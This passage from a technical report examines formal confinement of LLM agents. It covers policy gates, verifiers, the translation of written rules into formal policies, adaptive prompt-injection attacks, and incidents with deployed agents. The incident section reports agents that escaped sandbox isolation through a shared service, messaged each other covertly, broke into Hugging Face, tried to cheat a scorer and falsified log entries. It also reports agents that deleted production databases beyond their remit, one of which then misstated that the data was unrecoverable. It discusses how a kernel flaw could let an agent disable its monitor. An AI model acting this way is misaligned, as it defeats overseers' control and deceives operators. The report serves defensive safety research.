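All 289 fall under P(harm and S holds), the part of the bound on residual risk that covers harm occurring while the specification is satisfied. A better proof of the monitor would therefore not have prevented any of them.

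The 4.8 percent is the success rate among attacks, and most customers are not attackers, so it is not a forecast for a real service. The researchers also left out episodes that the benchmark could not score, 1,832 with the guard and 1,336 without it, often because a conversation had grown too long or the benchmark's judge had failed.

### After a call is blocked

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents continue a task after an action is blocked, using 2,970 τ-bench episodes with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A verifier reviewed each proposed action and could send it back with a reason. In the best case, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier caught 94.1 percent of the proposals that broke the rules. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

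This verifier was a language model rather than a formal policy. It was the same model as the agent, with instructions to check actions against written rules. After three rejections in a row, the software accepted the agent's last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, so it explains little of the result.

The figures for agents without a verifier put the finding in a different light:

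| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier and policy rules | Completed safely, with verifier and policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

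Safe completion was already close to zero, and the verifier left it unchanged or raised it slightly. The models were weak at these tasks and routinely made up customer and order details. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 93.7 percent of the retail episodes. In one unguarded episode, the customer did not want to give any personal information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345. The search returned an account, and the agent completed the task.

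The verifier's instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, since the agent needs such a search to verify anyone. A verifier that followed them would therefore have approved the search for John Doe. The shop avoids this gap by taking the customer's identity from the login.

The drawbacks were clearer than the benefit. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. After nearly 85 percent of the interventions, the agent found no safe alternative.

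*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls the verifier tax its most consequential finding but rates the evidence for it "Very Low". In the survey's scheme, this rating means that further studies would probably produce substantially different numbers. The finding comes from one study on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures. The survey also summarizes the finding as a reduction in safe success, which the original figures do not support. The figures also do not support the survey's explanation that blocked agents looked for other unsafe routes, since agents without a verifier completed about as many tasks unsafely, or more.

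In one study that used fixed rules rather than a model to check actions, confinement increased the share of tasks that agents solved. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, placed four small programs in front of the airline tools in τ²-bench. Each program checked a proposed change against the database and blocked it if it broke a rule. The share of tasks that GPT-4o mini solved rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repetition with three times as many trials gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though in a single small experiment.

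Blocking helped because the airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. A wrongful cancellation leaves the database in the wrong final state, and the agent gets no error message. If a rule blocks the call, the agent can try something else. In one task, the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled it correctly in all 16 attempts with the rules in place, but at most once in 16 without them. In the retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests, extra rules did not help.

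The rule on when a customer may cancel produced almost all of the gain. It stopped 161 calls, all correctly. A rule about baggage stopped 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. Both rules ran exactly as written, so a proof that the programs implement their rules would not have distinguished the good rule from the bad one. Reddy and colleagues tested the rules on the same 50 tasks they used to write them, which may make the gain look larger than it would be on new tasks.

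Even when a refusal was correct, the agent often failed to recover from it. In one airline task, the same rule repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. When LeanGuard refused an action without explanation, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in only 5.5 percent of cases. Explaining the broken rule raised this to 9.1 percent.

Sankar and colleagues used Lean to search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of the 252 calls that LeanGuard had blocked because of a wrong argument, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only after the experiments, so nobody yet knows how much it would help a working agent.

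### Stronger models and attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used small or older models, and none used the strongest models available by late 2026. A stronger model may recover from refusals more often, as the airline results suggest, but it may also do more harm within the rules. Among the four Qwen3.5 models, the success rate of direct DTap attacks despite LeanGuard rose with size, from 3.3 percent for the smallest to 11.0 percent for the largest. The rate was 3.7 percent for the larger Qwen3.8 model, from a later release, so size alone does not determine the risk.

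The attacks were mostly fixed in advance, which can make a defense look better than it is. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite injections repeatedly, telling it only whether each attempt had succeeded. One filter had blocked every standard attack on a GPT-4o mini agent, but 28 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded against it. Some defenses that restrict an agent's actions, including Progent, held up much better. Vague requests were the most dangerous. If an employee tells the shop's agent to "do whatever the latest letter asks," whoever wrote the letter chooses what the agent does.

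Even attackers who adapt to a filter may not look for gaps in a formal specification. The ten injections written for TACIT were meant to make the agent print secrets, which the type system is designed to prevent. Some included ready-made Scala code for reading the files. An attacker who knew the type system's limits would instead try to exploit permitted external commands or timing, which the types do not cover.

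## Experiments on turning written rules into formal policies

Most companies already have written rules for their staff, but a monitor needs them in a form a program can check. LeanGuard's formal policy left out several requirements of the written policy, and the monitor then allowed calls that violated them. A missing or weak rule adds to P(harm and S holds), while an overly strict one blocks legitimate work.

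### From a policy document to tool rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often such translations go wrong. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a gate that checks each tool call. It splits the document into clauses, and a language model (Gemma 4, with 26 billion parameters) reads each clause five times and proposes candidate rules. Each candidate consists of the tools it applies to and a condition, which the model must choose from a list that people wrote beforehand, with entries such as "the user has not been authenticated". An ordinary program then repairs or rejects defective candidates, merges duplicates and keeps only the rules that most of the five readings produced.

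The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation by looking up the customer's ID. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule therefore blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer or used any tool.

Let T be the set of tools that a rule blocks until some condition is met, and E the set of tools that can bring the condition about. The rule can never be satisfied if

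**E ⊆ T.**

NOMOS repairs such a rule by removing the tools in E from T. For the login rule, it unblocked the two lookups and kept the other tools blocked. The check examines one rule at a time, so two rules can still block each other if each guards the tool the other needs. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

The program found five kinds of defect:

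| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule depends on an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools, and the program cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
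| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The program rejected no candidates for naming a nonexistent tool. The model's mistakes were in how it connected real conditions to real tools. The percentages do not measure the share of clauses the model misread, because one misread clause can produce a defective candidate in each of the five readings.

After all the checks, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched the checks off, and 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules that the compiler produced could never work as intended. Every rule produced with the checks on could work.

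### Rules that are too strict or too weak

A rule that can work may still be wrong. One telecom policy required the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that passed every check but forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

Yu and colleagues caught the problem by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task, and counting how many of its tool calls the new rules would have refused. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but the same condition would have refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that restores a suspended phone line. The researchers therefore assess each combination of rule and tool separately, and flag any that would have refused at least 90 percent of the calls in these conversations.

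The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules, although one airline rule was too strict. Under the policy, "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but a customer may upgrade the cabin and keep the same flights. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and the compiled rule blocked it for every basic economy booking. In the replayed conversations, this rule refused 15 cabin changes. At least four were legitimate, while the others may have broken different parts of the policy.

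This kind of replay can't show that a rule is too weak. If a rule never blocks anything, it may be useless, or the agent may not have broken it in those conversations.

Yu and colleagues wrote one-page security policies for the four task sets in AgentDojo and compiled them, but some of the resulting rules were weak. In the workplace-chat tasks, the compiler applied the condition "the recipient is unknown" to tools without an argument called "recipient". The gate treated the condition as false whenever the argument was missing, so the rule never blocked a call. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials, all through tools that this rule was supposed to guard. On τ²-bench, the same kind of mismatch would have blocked the tool permanently, because LeanGuard denies a call when data is missing. That at least makes the mistake visible, since customers will complain.

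The researchers added a check that finds these mismatches and substitutes a broader condition, which covers any target the user did not name. No attack succeeded afterward, but the share of ordinary chat tasks that the agent completed fell from 57.1 to 14.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent without a gate. Both the attacks and ordinary workplace chat tasks often involve opening a link or writing to a channel that the agent found in a message, so the rule applies to both.

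In the travel tasks, the written policy required the title and participants of any new calendar event to match what the user had asked for. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. When one user asked the agent to send an email, the rule therefore allowed the agent to follow a planted instruction to create a calendar event. In another compilation of the same policy, the same model produced a rule that would have blocked the event, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

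### What the gate still let through

On τ²-bench, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116) in the airline tasks, and from 30.8 percent (188 of 611) to 6.9 percent (40 of 582) in the retail tasks. The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. It still solved 47.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 39.2 percent without the gate, although that difference could be due to chance.

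The three remaining airline violations all concerned baggage charges. The 40 in retail had several causes:

- 21 broke one of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. One forbids refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with (gift cards are allowed), and the other forbids exchanging an item for itself.
- 14 lacked a valid confirmation from the customer. The confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's stored address. This accounts for nine of the calls directly and for four more that reused the same confirmation.
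- 5 changed an order that the agent had not looked up first, and the compiler had produced no rule for this.

With one exception among the 14, the gate enforced its rules correctly and the rules were incomplete.

The true number of violations may be higher. Yu and colleagues counted them with a separate set of handwritten rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, so violations of a clause that neither set covers were not counted. The compiler proposed rules for only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12.

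### Mistakes by human authors

The handwritten rules contained mistakes too. To test them, Yu and colleagues gave 160 calls to an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and investigated each disagreement between the judge and the rules. The nine retail rules then in use had missed three violations of the clauses on refund cards and exchanges. Adding a rule for each clause raised the measured violation rate from 27.7 to 30.8 percent without the gate and from 3.3 to 6.9 percent with it. The earlier rules had therefore missed about half of the violations that remained with the gate.

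Like the compiler's rules, the handwritten airline rules wrongly forbade all changes to basic economy bookings, including cabin upgrades. Comparing the two sets could not reveal this error because both contained it. The judge was no more reliable. It treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period, and according to the records, it was wrong in 30 of the 77 disagreements about clauses the handwritten rules were meant to cover.

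Other handwritten rules have had similar faults. The baggage rule that Reddy and colleagues wrote for the same airline tasks mostly blocked legitimate calls. An Amazon engineer made a specification vacuous by writing "and" instead of "or".

These examples show that a human-written policy is not a safe standard for judging a machine's translation, though they come from a few expert authors and so can't show how often people misread a policy or a formal rule. When Yu and colleagues used the handwritten airline rules in the gate, the agent solved 42.8 percent of its tasks, slightly fewer than with the compiled rules.

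### How often translations keep their meaning

The survey by Dantas and colleagues calls specification the bottleneck of the field. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 percent of one language model's translations into a planning language and 34.2 percent of another's were correct in meaning. These much-quoted figures suggest that language models are poor translators, but they come from a single 2024 study.

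That study is *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They gave models English descriptions of a starting situation and a goal, and asked them to translate each into PDDL, a standard language for planning software. The problems came from three simple worlds where robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. GPT-4o, without examples or extra training, translated 24.8 percent correctly. The 34.2 percent figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on the task.

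About 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were well-formed, and 94.4 percent described a problem that planning software could solve, but most described a different problem from the one in the original description. A company that tested only whether the planner found a solution would have accepted nearly all of them, just as a proof checker accepts a correct proof of the wrong specification.

To check whether a translation had the right meaning, Zuo and colleagues converted it and a correct answer into graphs of objects and facts. They added facts that the goal implies but doesn't state. A translation counted as correct if renaming its objects could make the two graphs identical. This method accepts different wordings of the same problem.

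The scores are low partly because models often sorted the objects into types, which two of the three worlds do not use. The models probably did this because many published versions of those worlds do use types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake, so the figure of 24.8 percent understates how often GPT-4o preserved the meaning. The figure also comes from puzzles rather than safety rules.

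Newer models did far better on an easier task. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Employees of a video game testing company wrote 90 goals in plain English, more than half of them by people who had never used PDDL. The models translated 92 to 96 percent of the goals correctly. The task was easier because the models had to translate only the goal, while the prompt supplied a formal description of the game world and a list of its objects.

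Half of the 90 goals could not be stated in the vocabulary provided, and the correct response was to say so. Each of the six models nevertheless wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45, and this was the most common error for five of them. The models made many more such errors with an earlier version of the prompt, before Balyo and colleagues added a list of reasons why a goal might be impossible to express.

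This kind of error is easy to overlook in a safety policy, because a reviewer who sees a formal rule next to a clause may assume the clause is covered. NOMOS made this error in AgentDojo's office tasks. The written policy forbids forwarding content from emails or files to an address the user did not name. The compiled rule instead checks whether the message contains a link the user did not mention. Another rule happened to check the address.

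The evidence is similar for temporal logic, which LeanGuard uses for rules about the order of events. Dantas and colleagues report that leading models write well-formed formulas more than 90 percent of the time but capture the intended meaning less often. None of the studies they reviewed reported an error rate below 10 percent on open-ended tasks. Several of those studies concern translation in general rather than rules for agents.

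### A rule about an empty list

A formal rule can also be correct, proved and useless. This happened in the tests by Moon and Varshney, whose theorem guarantees that an agent framework obeys its policy whatever the model does. Their software uses language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, to write the policy and the proof. It starts from a template that people prepared, with a list of files read, a list of tools called and a step counter. One rule in the template requires every tool on the list to be permitted:

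**For every j with 0 ≤ j < |tool_calls|, tool_calls[j] ∈ allowed_tools.**

One of the two test programs answered questions by reading documents and was supposed to read only those on an approved list. The template had no field for documents. Normally, the model that writes the policy cannot see the program's code, so that it can't simply restate what the code does. Without seeing the code, the model used `tool_calls` to represent documents, and the resulting rule required every document to be on the approved list.

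For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran a version in which the model had access to the code. This time it did not treat documents as tools. It left `tool_calls` unchanged at every step, with a comment that the program had no list of permitted tools. Because `tool_calls` stayed empty, there was no j for the rule to test. The rule was therefore true in every run, but the proof did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

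This policy passed all three of the quality checks that Moon and Varshney had built:

1. The resolution check requires the specification to be well-formed and pass Dafny's type checker within 30 seconds.
2. The vacuity check removes most of the content from the proof. If Dafny still accepts it, the specification demands too little.
3. The discrimination check has a language model put a plausible mistake into the proof. Dafny must reject the result.

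The damaged proofs failed, as they should, but because of other requirements, such as the requirement that the recorded history match the number of steps. The checks test the specification as a whole and do not test whether each rule in it ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list the policy restricts can contain something.

The refund shop could make this mistake if its template has a list for payments but none for store credit. If its agent compensates customers only with credit, the list stays empty, and the rule "no payment exceeds the order's price" holds no matter how much credit the agent gives.

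Moon and Varshney ran their software only four times, on two programs, so the case does not show how common such rules are. The version that worked also has a weakness, since a reviewer cannot understand what the proof guarantees without knowing that "tools" means documents.

### Policies from plain English in AgentCore

Amazon already offers this kind of translation to its customers. In AgentCore, an administrator can describe in English which tools an agent may call and under what conditions, and a language model drafts the rules in Cedar. According to AWS, the software then runs Cedar's usual checks on the draft and uses any errors they find to guide corrections.

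In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits refunds if the customer's tier is "Gold" and also "Platinum". No customer has both, so the rule permits no refunds. The author meant "or" but wrote "and", a mistake that AWS says both people and AI systems make. Another rule allows a bulk discount if the order has at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

AWS says these checks significantly improve the accuracy of the generated rules but gives no figure. A wrong limit can still pass the checks, for example if the shop asks for a limit of 500 dollars and the model writes 5,000.

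Comparing a new policy with an old one can catch some errors of this kind. In another AWS example, a rule allows discounts on large orders unless they include limited-edition products. An administrator changes the exception to "unless they include limited-edition products and have more than 200 items". The new rule allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the longer condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the policy has become more permissive. The comparison helps only if the old policy was right, so it can't catch errors in the first draft.

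### Whether stronger models would close the gap

Better models will probably make fewer outright translation errors. The PDDL results suggest this, although the tasks differ. Both studies also used older models than the best ones available in late 2026.

A stronger model still produced the defects that NOMOS looks for. When Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy again with a frontier model, six of the 91 candidate rules depended on an argument that the tool did not have, compared with 8 of 79 for the small model. The frontier model also produced a rule that blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer had logged in, although the airline tasks have no login tool. The compiler rejected the six candidates, and the gate dropped the login rule when it loaded the finished set. With the remaining rules, the agent solved about as many tasks as it did with the small model's rules. For this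 kind of mistake, simple checks are cheaper than a better model, and a company can use both.

Neither helps if the written policy is ambiguous. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of an action and get a "yes" before it changes the database. If a customer says yes to canceling two bookings, the policy doesn't specify whether the agent may cancel both or must ask again before the second. Yu and colleagues assumed that each change needs its own confirmation. If one "yes" covers every action the agent has listed, the violation rate without a gate falls from 66.3 to 36.8 percent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 13.6 percent in retail.

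The choice of reading even affects whether the gate helped. The share of retail tasks that the agent completed without a violation rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent under the strict reading, but only from 47.1 to 47.8 percent under the looser one, an increase that could be due to chance. Of the 77 disagreements between the handwritten rules and the AI judge, 43 were about how to interpret the policy, and 24 of those concerned this choice.

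A translator can ask the rule's author what a clause means. Dantas and colleagues describe a system, NL2Spec, that does this, but errors persisted when requirements were new or ambiguous. The author may not know the answer until the rule is in use. Yu and colleagues' first banking policy required users to confirm each change separately. The test users gave only one instruction and never replied, so the rule blocked ordinary work. The researchers then required only that the user had asked for the change.

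Their final policy still blocks some legitimate payments. It allows money to go only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the payment history. When one user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in that bill, the gate blocks the payment. If it accepted account numbers from bills, an attacker could plant a false one. Even a perfect translator would produce the same rule, so the bank would still have to decide whether to block such payments, accept the risk or ask the customer to confirm the account.

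## What incidents with deployed agents show

Few of the operators in the incidents below had formally confined their agents, so the incidents test the assumptions behind confinement rather than the proofs. For each incident, one can ask which premise of a proof would have been false and whether a type check or policy gate would have stopped the agent.

### Isolated agents with a shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox and was meant to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. To let the agents install software, OpenAI connected the sandboxes to an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents exchanged messages through this service, used it to reach the internet, and broke into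 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers at the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behavior in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept a cheated answer. They believed that the scorer checked how an agent had obtained its answer, but it did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

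Two assumptions were false. The first was that the agents had no shared place to write. According to OpenAI's technical report, many workloads used the same credential for the package service, and in May agents began using that credential to leave notes there, without exploiting any flaw. The second was that the service would contact the internet only to fetch packages, which proved false because the service had flaws its developer did not know about. In a formal guarantee, the missing separation would count under E and the faulty service under T.

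On July 5 and 6, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew of and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. The tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had found another way to store messages in the service and had reached the internet again.

A gate that let each agent only download packages from a fixed list would have stopped the notes. It might not have stopped all communication, because agents first noticed one another through traces of ordinary downloads. To exclude that as well, the specification would have to cover every pair of agents i and j:

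**If two runs differ only in what agent i does, agent j observes the same in both.**

Checking this rule, like checking observational determinism, requires comparing runs, so a gate can only enforce a stricter rule, such as giving each agent a private, read-only set of packages. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from this environment.

A type checker would have been hard to use here because the test measured whether agents could attack software, so they had to be able to run arbitrary commands. Agents with narrower jobs can still share a channel. If all of the refund shop's agents can read and edit the notes on a customer's record, an agent that needs a second agent's approval for a large refund could leave that agent instructions in the notes.

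Communication also makes an agent's ability harder to estimate. Some agents in the incident gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's results, even with a lot of time. An operator who tests agents one at a time will underestimate h(c), the chance that an agent triggers an existing flaw, for agents that can share what they find.

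The agents also tampered with the record of their actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all small in scale. A monitor whose rules depend on earlier calls should therefore keep its own record of them, outside the agent's sandbox.

### Deletions with valid permissions

Other agents have done damage without breaking any barrier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but he was able to restore it.

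Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company began giving each app separate development and production databases, and promised a mode in which the agent can only plan.

A policy gate could have enforced the freeze by refusing every change until Lemkin lifted it. A rule against deleting production data would not have worked, because the app used one database for both development and production, so the gate would have had to block either all deletions or none. Replit had to change the system before anyone could write a rule that protected only production data.

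According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database directly, but its changes can still reach it when a user publishes a new version. If the agent has changed the structure of the development database, for example by removing a column, Replit makes the same change in production. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This protection depends on the user understanding the warning, which is a serious concern because the product is aimed at people who don't program.

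**PocketOS.** On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a task that concerned only a test environment, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface, which carried it out immediately. On Railway's website, the same deletion would have taken effect only after 48 hours, and the user could have undone it.

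PocketOS's founder said that the company created the token to manage domain names and that Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab concedes that the token had more access than the work required, and that Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create.

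This was a failure of complete mediation, since Railway's delay applied to only one of the two routes to deletion. A gate that checked only the agent's tool names would probably have missed the deletion too, because the agent acted through a general command. Type-based confinement could have stopped it, because a TACIT program can contact Railway only if it holds a capability for that network address. The operator would have had to specify which addresses the agent may contact and keep the token out of any file the agent may read.

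Railway could also have enforced its own rule that every deletion remains reversible for 48 hours, whoever requests it, and it has since adopted this rule. Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, shows how a deletion could skip the delay. In the code it prints, a deletion is immediate if the request lacks certain fields or does not ask for a delay. The agent's command may or may not have run through this code, but the code's default is the opposite of LeanGuard's, which denies a call when information is missing.

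Abdelwahab now recommends Railway's MCP server, arguing that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That can be true only of calls that go through the server, because an agent that also has a terminal and a token with broad permissions can bypass it.

**Kiro.** In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage at AWS the previous December. Engineers had let the agent resolve a problem, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Employees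 also told the newspaper about a second outage involving another AI tool, a claim Amazon calls entirely false.

Accounts of the safeguards also conflict. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) reports that the agent normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's elevated permissions. The Decoder reports that peer review became mandatory only afterward, and Amazon lists it among the new safeguards. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to an AWS spokesperson, Kiro by default asks for authorization before taking any action.

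For confinement, it matters little whether the agent or the access controls were to blame. Either way, the rules in force permitted the deletion, so a gate proven to enforce them would have allowed it. This is harm that occurs while S holds. It could have been prevented by a rule against deleting a live environment before its replacement is running, or by a rule requiring a second person's approval for such a deletion. A monitor can enforce both rules if it has a reliable record of environments and approvals. Types would have helped only if the operator had given the agent fewer capabilities than the operator's own.

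Amazon argues, correctly, that the same misconfiguration could have caused trouble with any tool or with manual work. But an engineer with the same permissions might have tried a less drastic repair first, so a permission that engineers have used safely for years may not be safe to give an agent.

### A flaw beneath the sandbox

Many sandboxes rely on the operating system to keep programs apart. For example, all the containers on a machine share one kernel. On April 29, 2026, the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that lets an ordinary program take full control of the machine. It affects most Linux distributions released since 2017, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. Xint, the Theori team that found the flaw, explains that an attack can also cross from one container to another.

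In *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls Copy.Fail the worst Linux vulnerability in years. The standard container restrictions did not block it, so operators needed a custom restriction. The attack also leaves files on disk unchanged, so tools that look for altered files do not detect it.

If the refund shop runs a formally verified monitor on the same machine as its agent, an agent with full control of that machine could switch the monitor off, replace its rules or use the monitor's password for the payment system. The proof would still be correct, but the monitor would no longer be tamper-proof. An auditor who compared the monitor's file with the verified version might still find that they match.

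An agent limited to tool calls has no direct way to use such a flaw. A well-typed TACIT program shouldn't have one either, unless it is allowed to launch external commands. If an agent has a terminal, a gate would have to recognize the attack inside a program that the agent had just written. The useful specification is then a short list of the kernel requests that the agent's programs may make, with all others refused. The operator can also put the monitor on another machine, or give each agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. Bugcrowd, a security vendor, places sandboxes for AI-written code in its highest risk group and recommends small virtual machines of this kind.

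Copy Fail also shows how quickly a risk can change while the software stays the same. On affected machines, the probability θ that an exploitable flaw exists had been 1 since 2017, though operators could not have known. The chance that anyone would trigger the flaw was presumably small until a researcher suspected this type of bug and an AI tool searched the relevant part of the kernel in about an hour. UCLA reports that a working exploit was public within a day of the disclosure. By May 1, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) was warning that an exploit was already circulating.

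OpenAI's agents took advantage of this kind of delay. On July 19, they used a different Linux flaw to gain control of a machine inside OpenAI, starting from a published exploit. SIRP's *CVE-2026-53362* (2026) dates the flaw's publication to July 4, 15 days earlier. If an operator takes 15 days to install each fix and two such flaws become public in a year, its machines are open to a known attack for 30 days, or about 8 percent of the year. That figure is a minimum, because flaws exist before anyone publishes them. This exposure to known flaws is one of the few environment assumptions an operator can measure, using its own update records. OpenAI now requires small virtual machines for all workloads in the affected research environment.

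### Missing totals and interested witnesses

Only the OpenAI incident comes with even a rough count of the agents launched. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6 percent of them used the message board. That share is a poor guide to ordinary deployments. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. No public count exists of the tasks that the Replit, Cursor and Kiro agents completed without trouble.

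Public incidents are also a skewed sample. A deleted database is obvious within minutes, whereas a customer may never notice that an agent has misstated a bill. All of the harm that got past the monitor in the LeanGuard experiments was of this less visible kind. Attempts that a gate blocks seldom become news either. Even at OpenAI, one team saw message-board activity in late May, and a security alert on June 27 led staff to the same tests, but those staff advised that there was no need to stop the tests. The public first heard of the break-in when Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents.

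Most of the accounts come from parties with something to protect. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they had only six days on site, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not verify OpenAI's account. Fortune (2026) notes that only OpenAI's report covers the full period before and after the attack. By OpenAI's own timeline, agents built a message board in May and again in July, after the repairs, though the company calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months.

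Replit, Railway and Amazon each explained a failure of their own product. The evidence against them comes from affected customers and, in Amazon's case, from unnamed employees. The most reliable details are those that both sides accept, such as what PocketOS's token could access and the overly broad permissions at AWS.

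## How the gaps can be audited, and how well the methods work

An operator can look for false assumptions before the agent starts work by testing the rule, the glue code, the environment and the proof checker, and can repeat the tests when something changes. Researchers have measured how many faults such tests find, though mostly in verified file systems, blockchain software and authorization engines rather than in monitors for AI agents.

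### Rules that require too little

In January 2022, Notional Finance discovered a flaw in one of its smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that would let someone spend the same money twice. The contract was already in use and had been proved to meet its specification. In *IronSpec* (2024), Goldweber, Yu and colleagues trace the flaw to a vacuous part of the specification that reviewers had missed.

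A vacuity check looks for requirements that can never have any effect. Priya and colleagues built one that tests, for each requirement, whether any run of the program can reach it, and it found the condition with "and" in place of "or". Compilers sometimes copy a requirement to several places, so the tool reports a fault only if no run reaches any of the copies. Compilers also delete code that can never run, which may remove the faulty requirement before the check starts. The tool lists these deletions, but many are unrelated to the specification, and Priya and colleagues had not solved this problem.

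A vacuity check has to examine every rule separately. Moon and Varshney's three checks tested the specification as a whole and accepted a rule about a list that was always empty.

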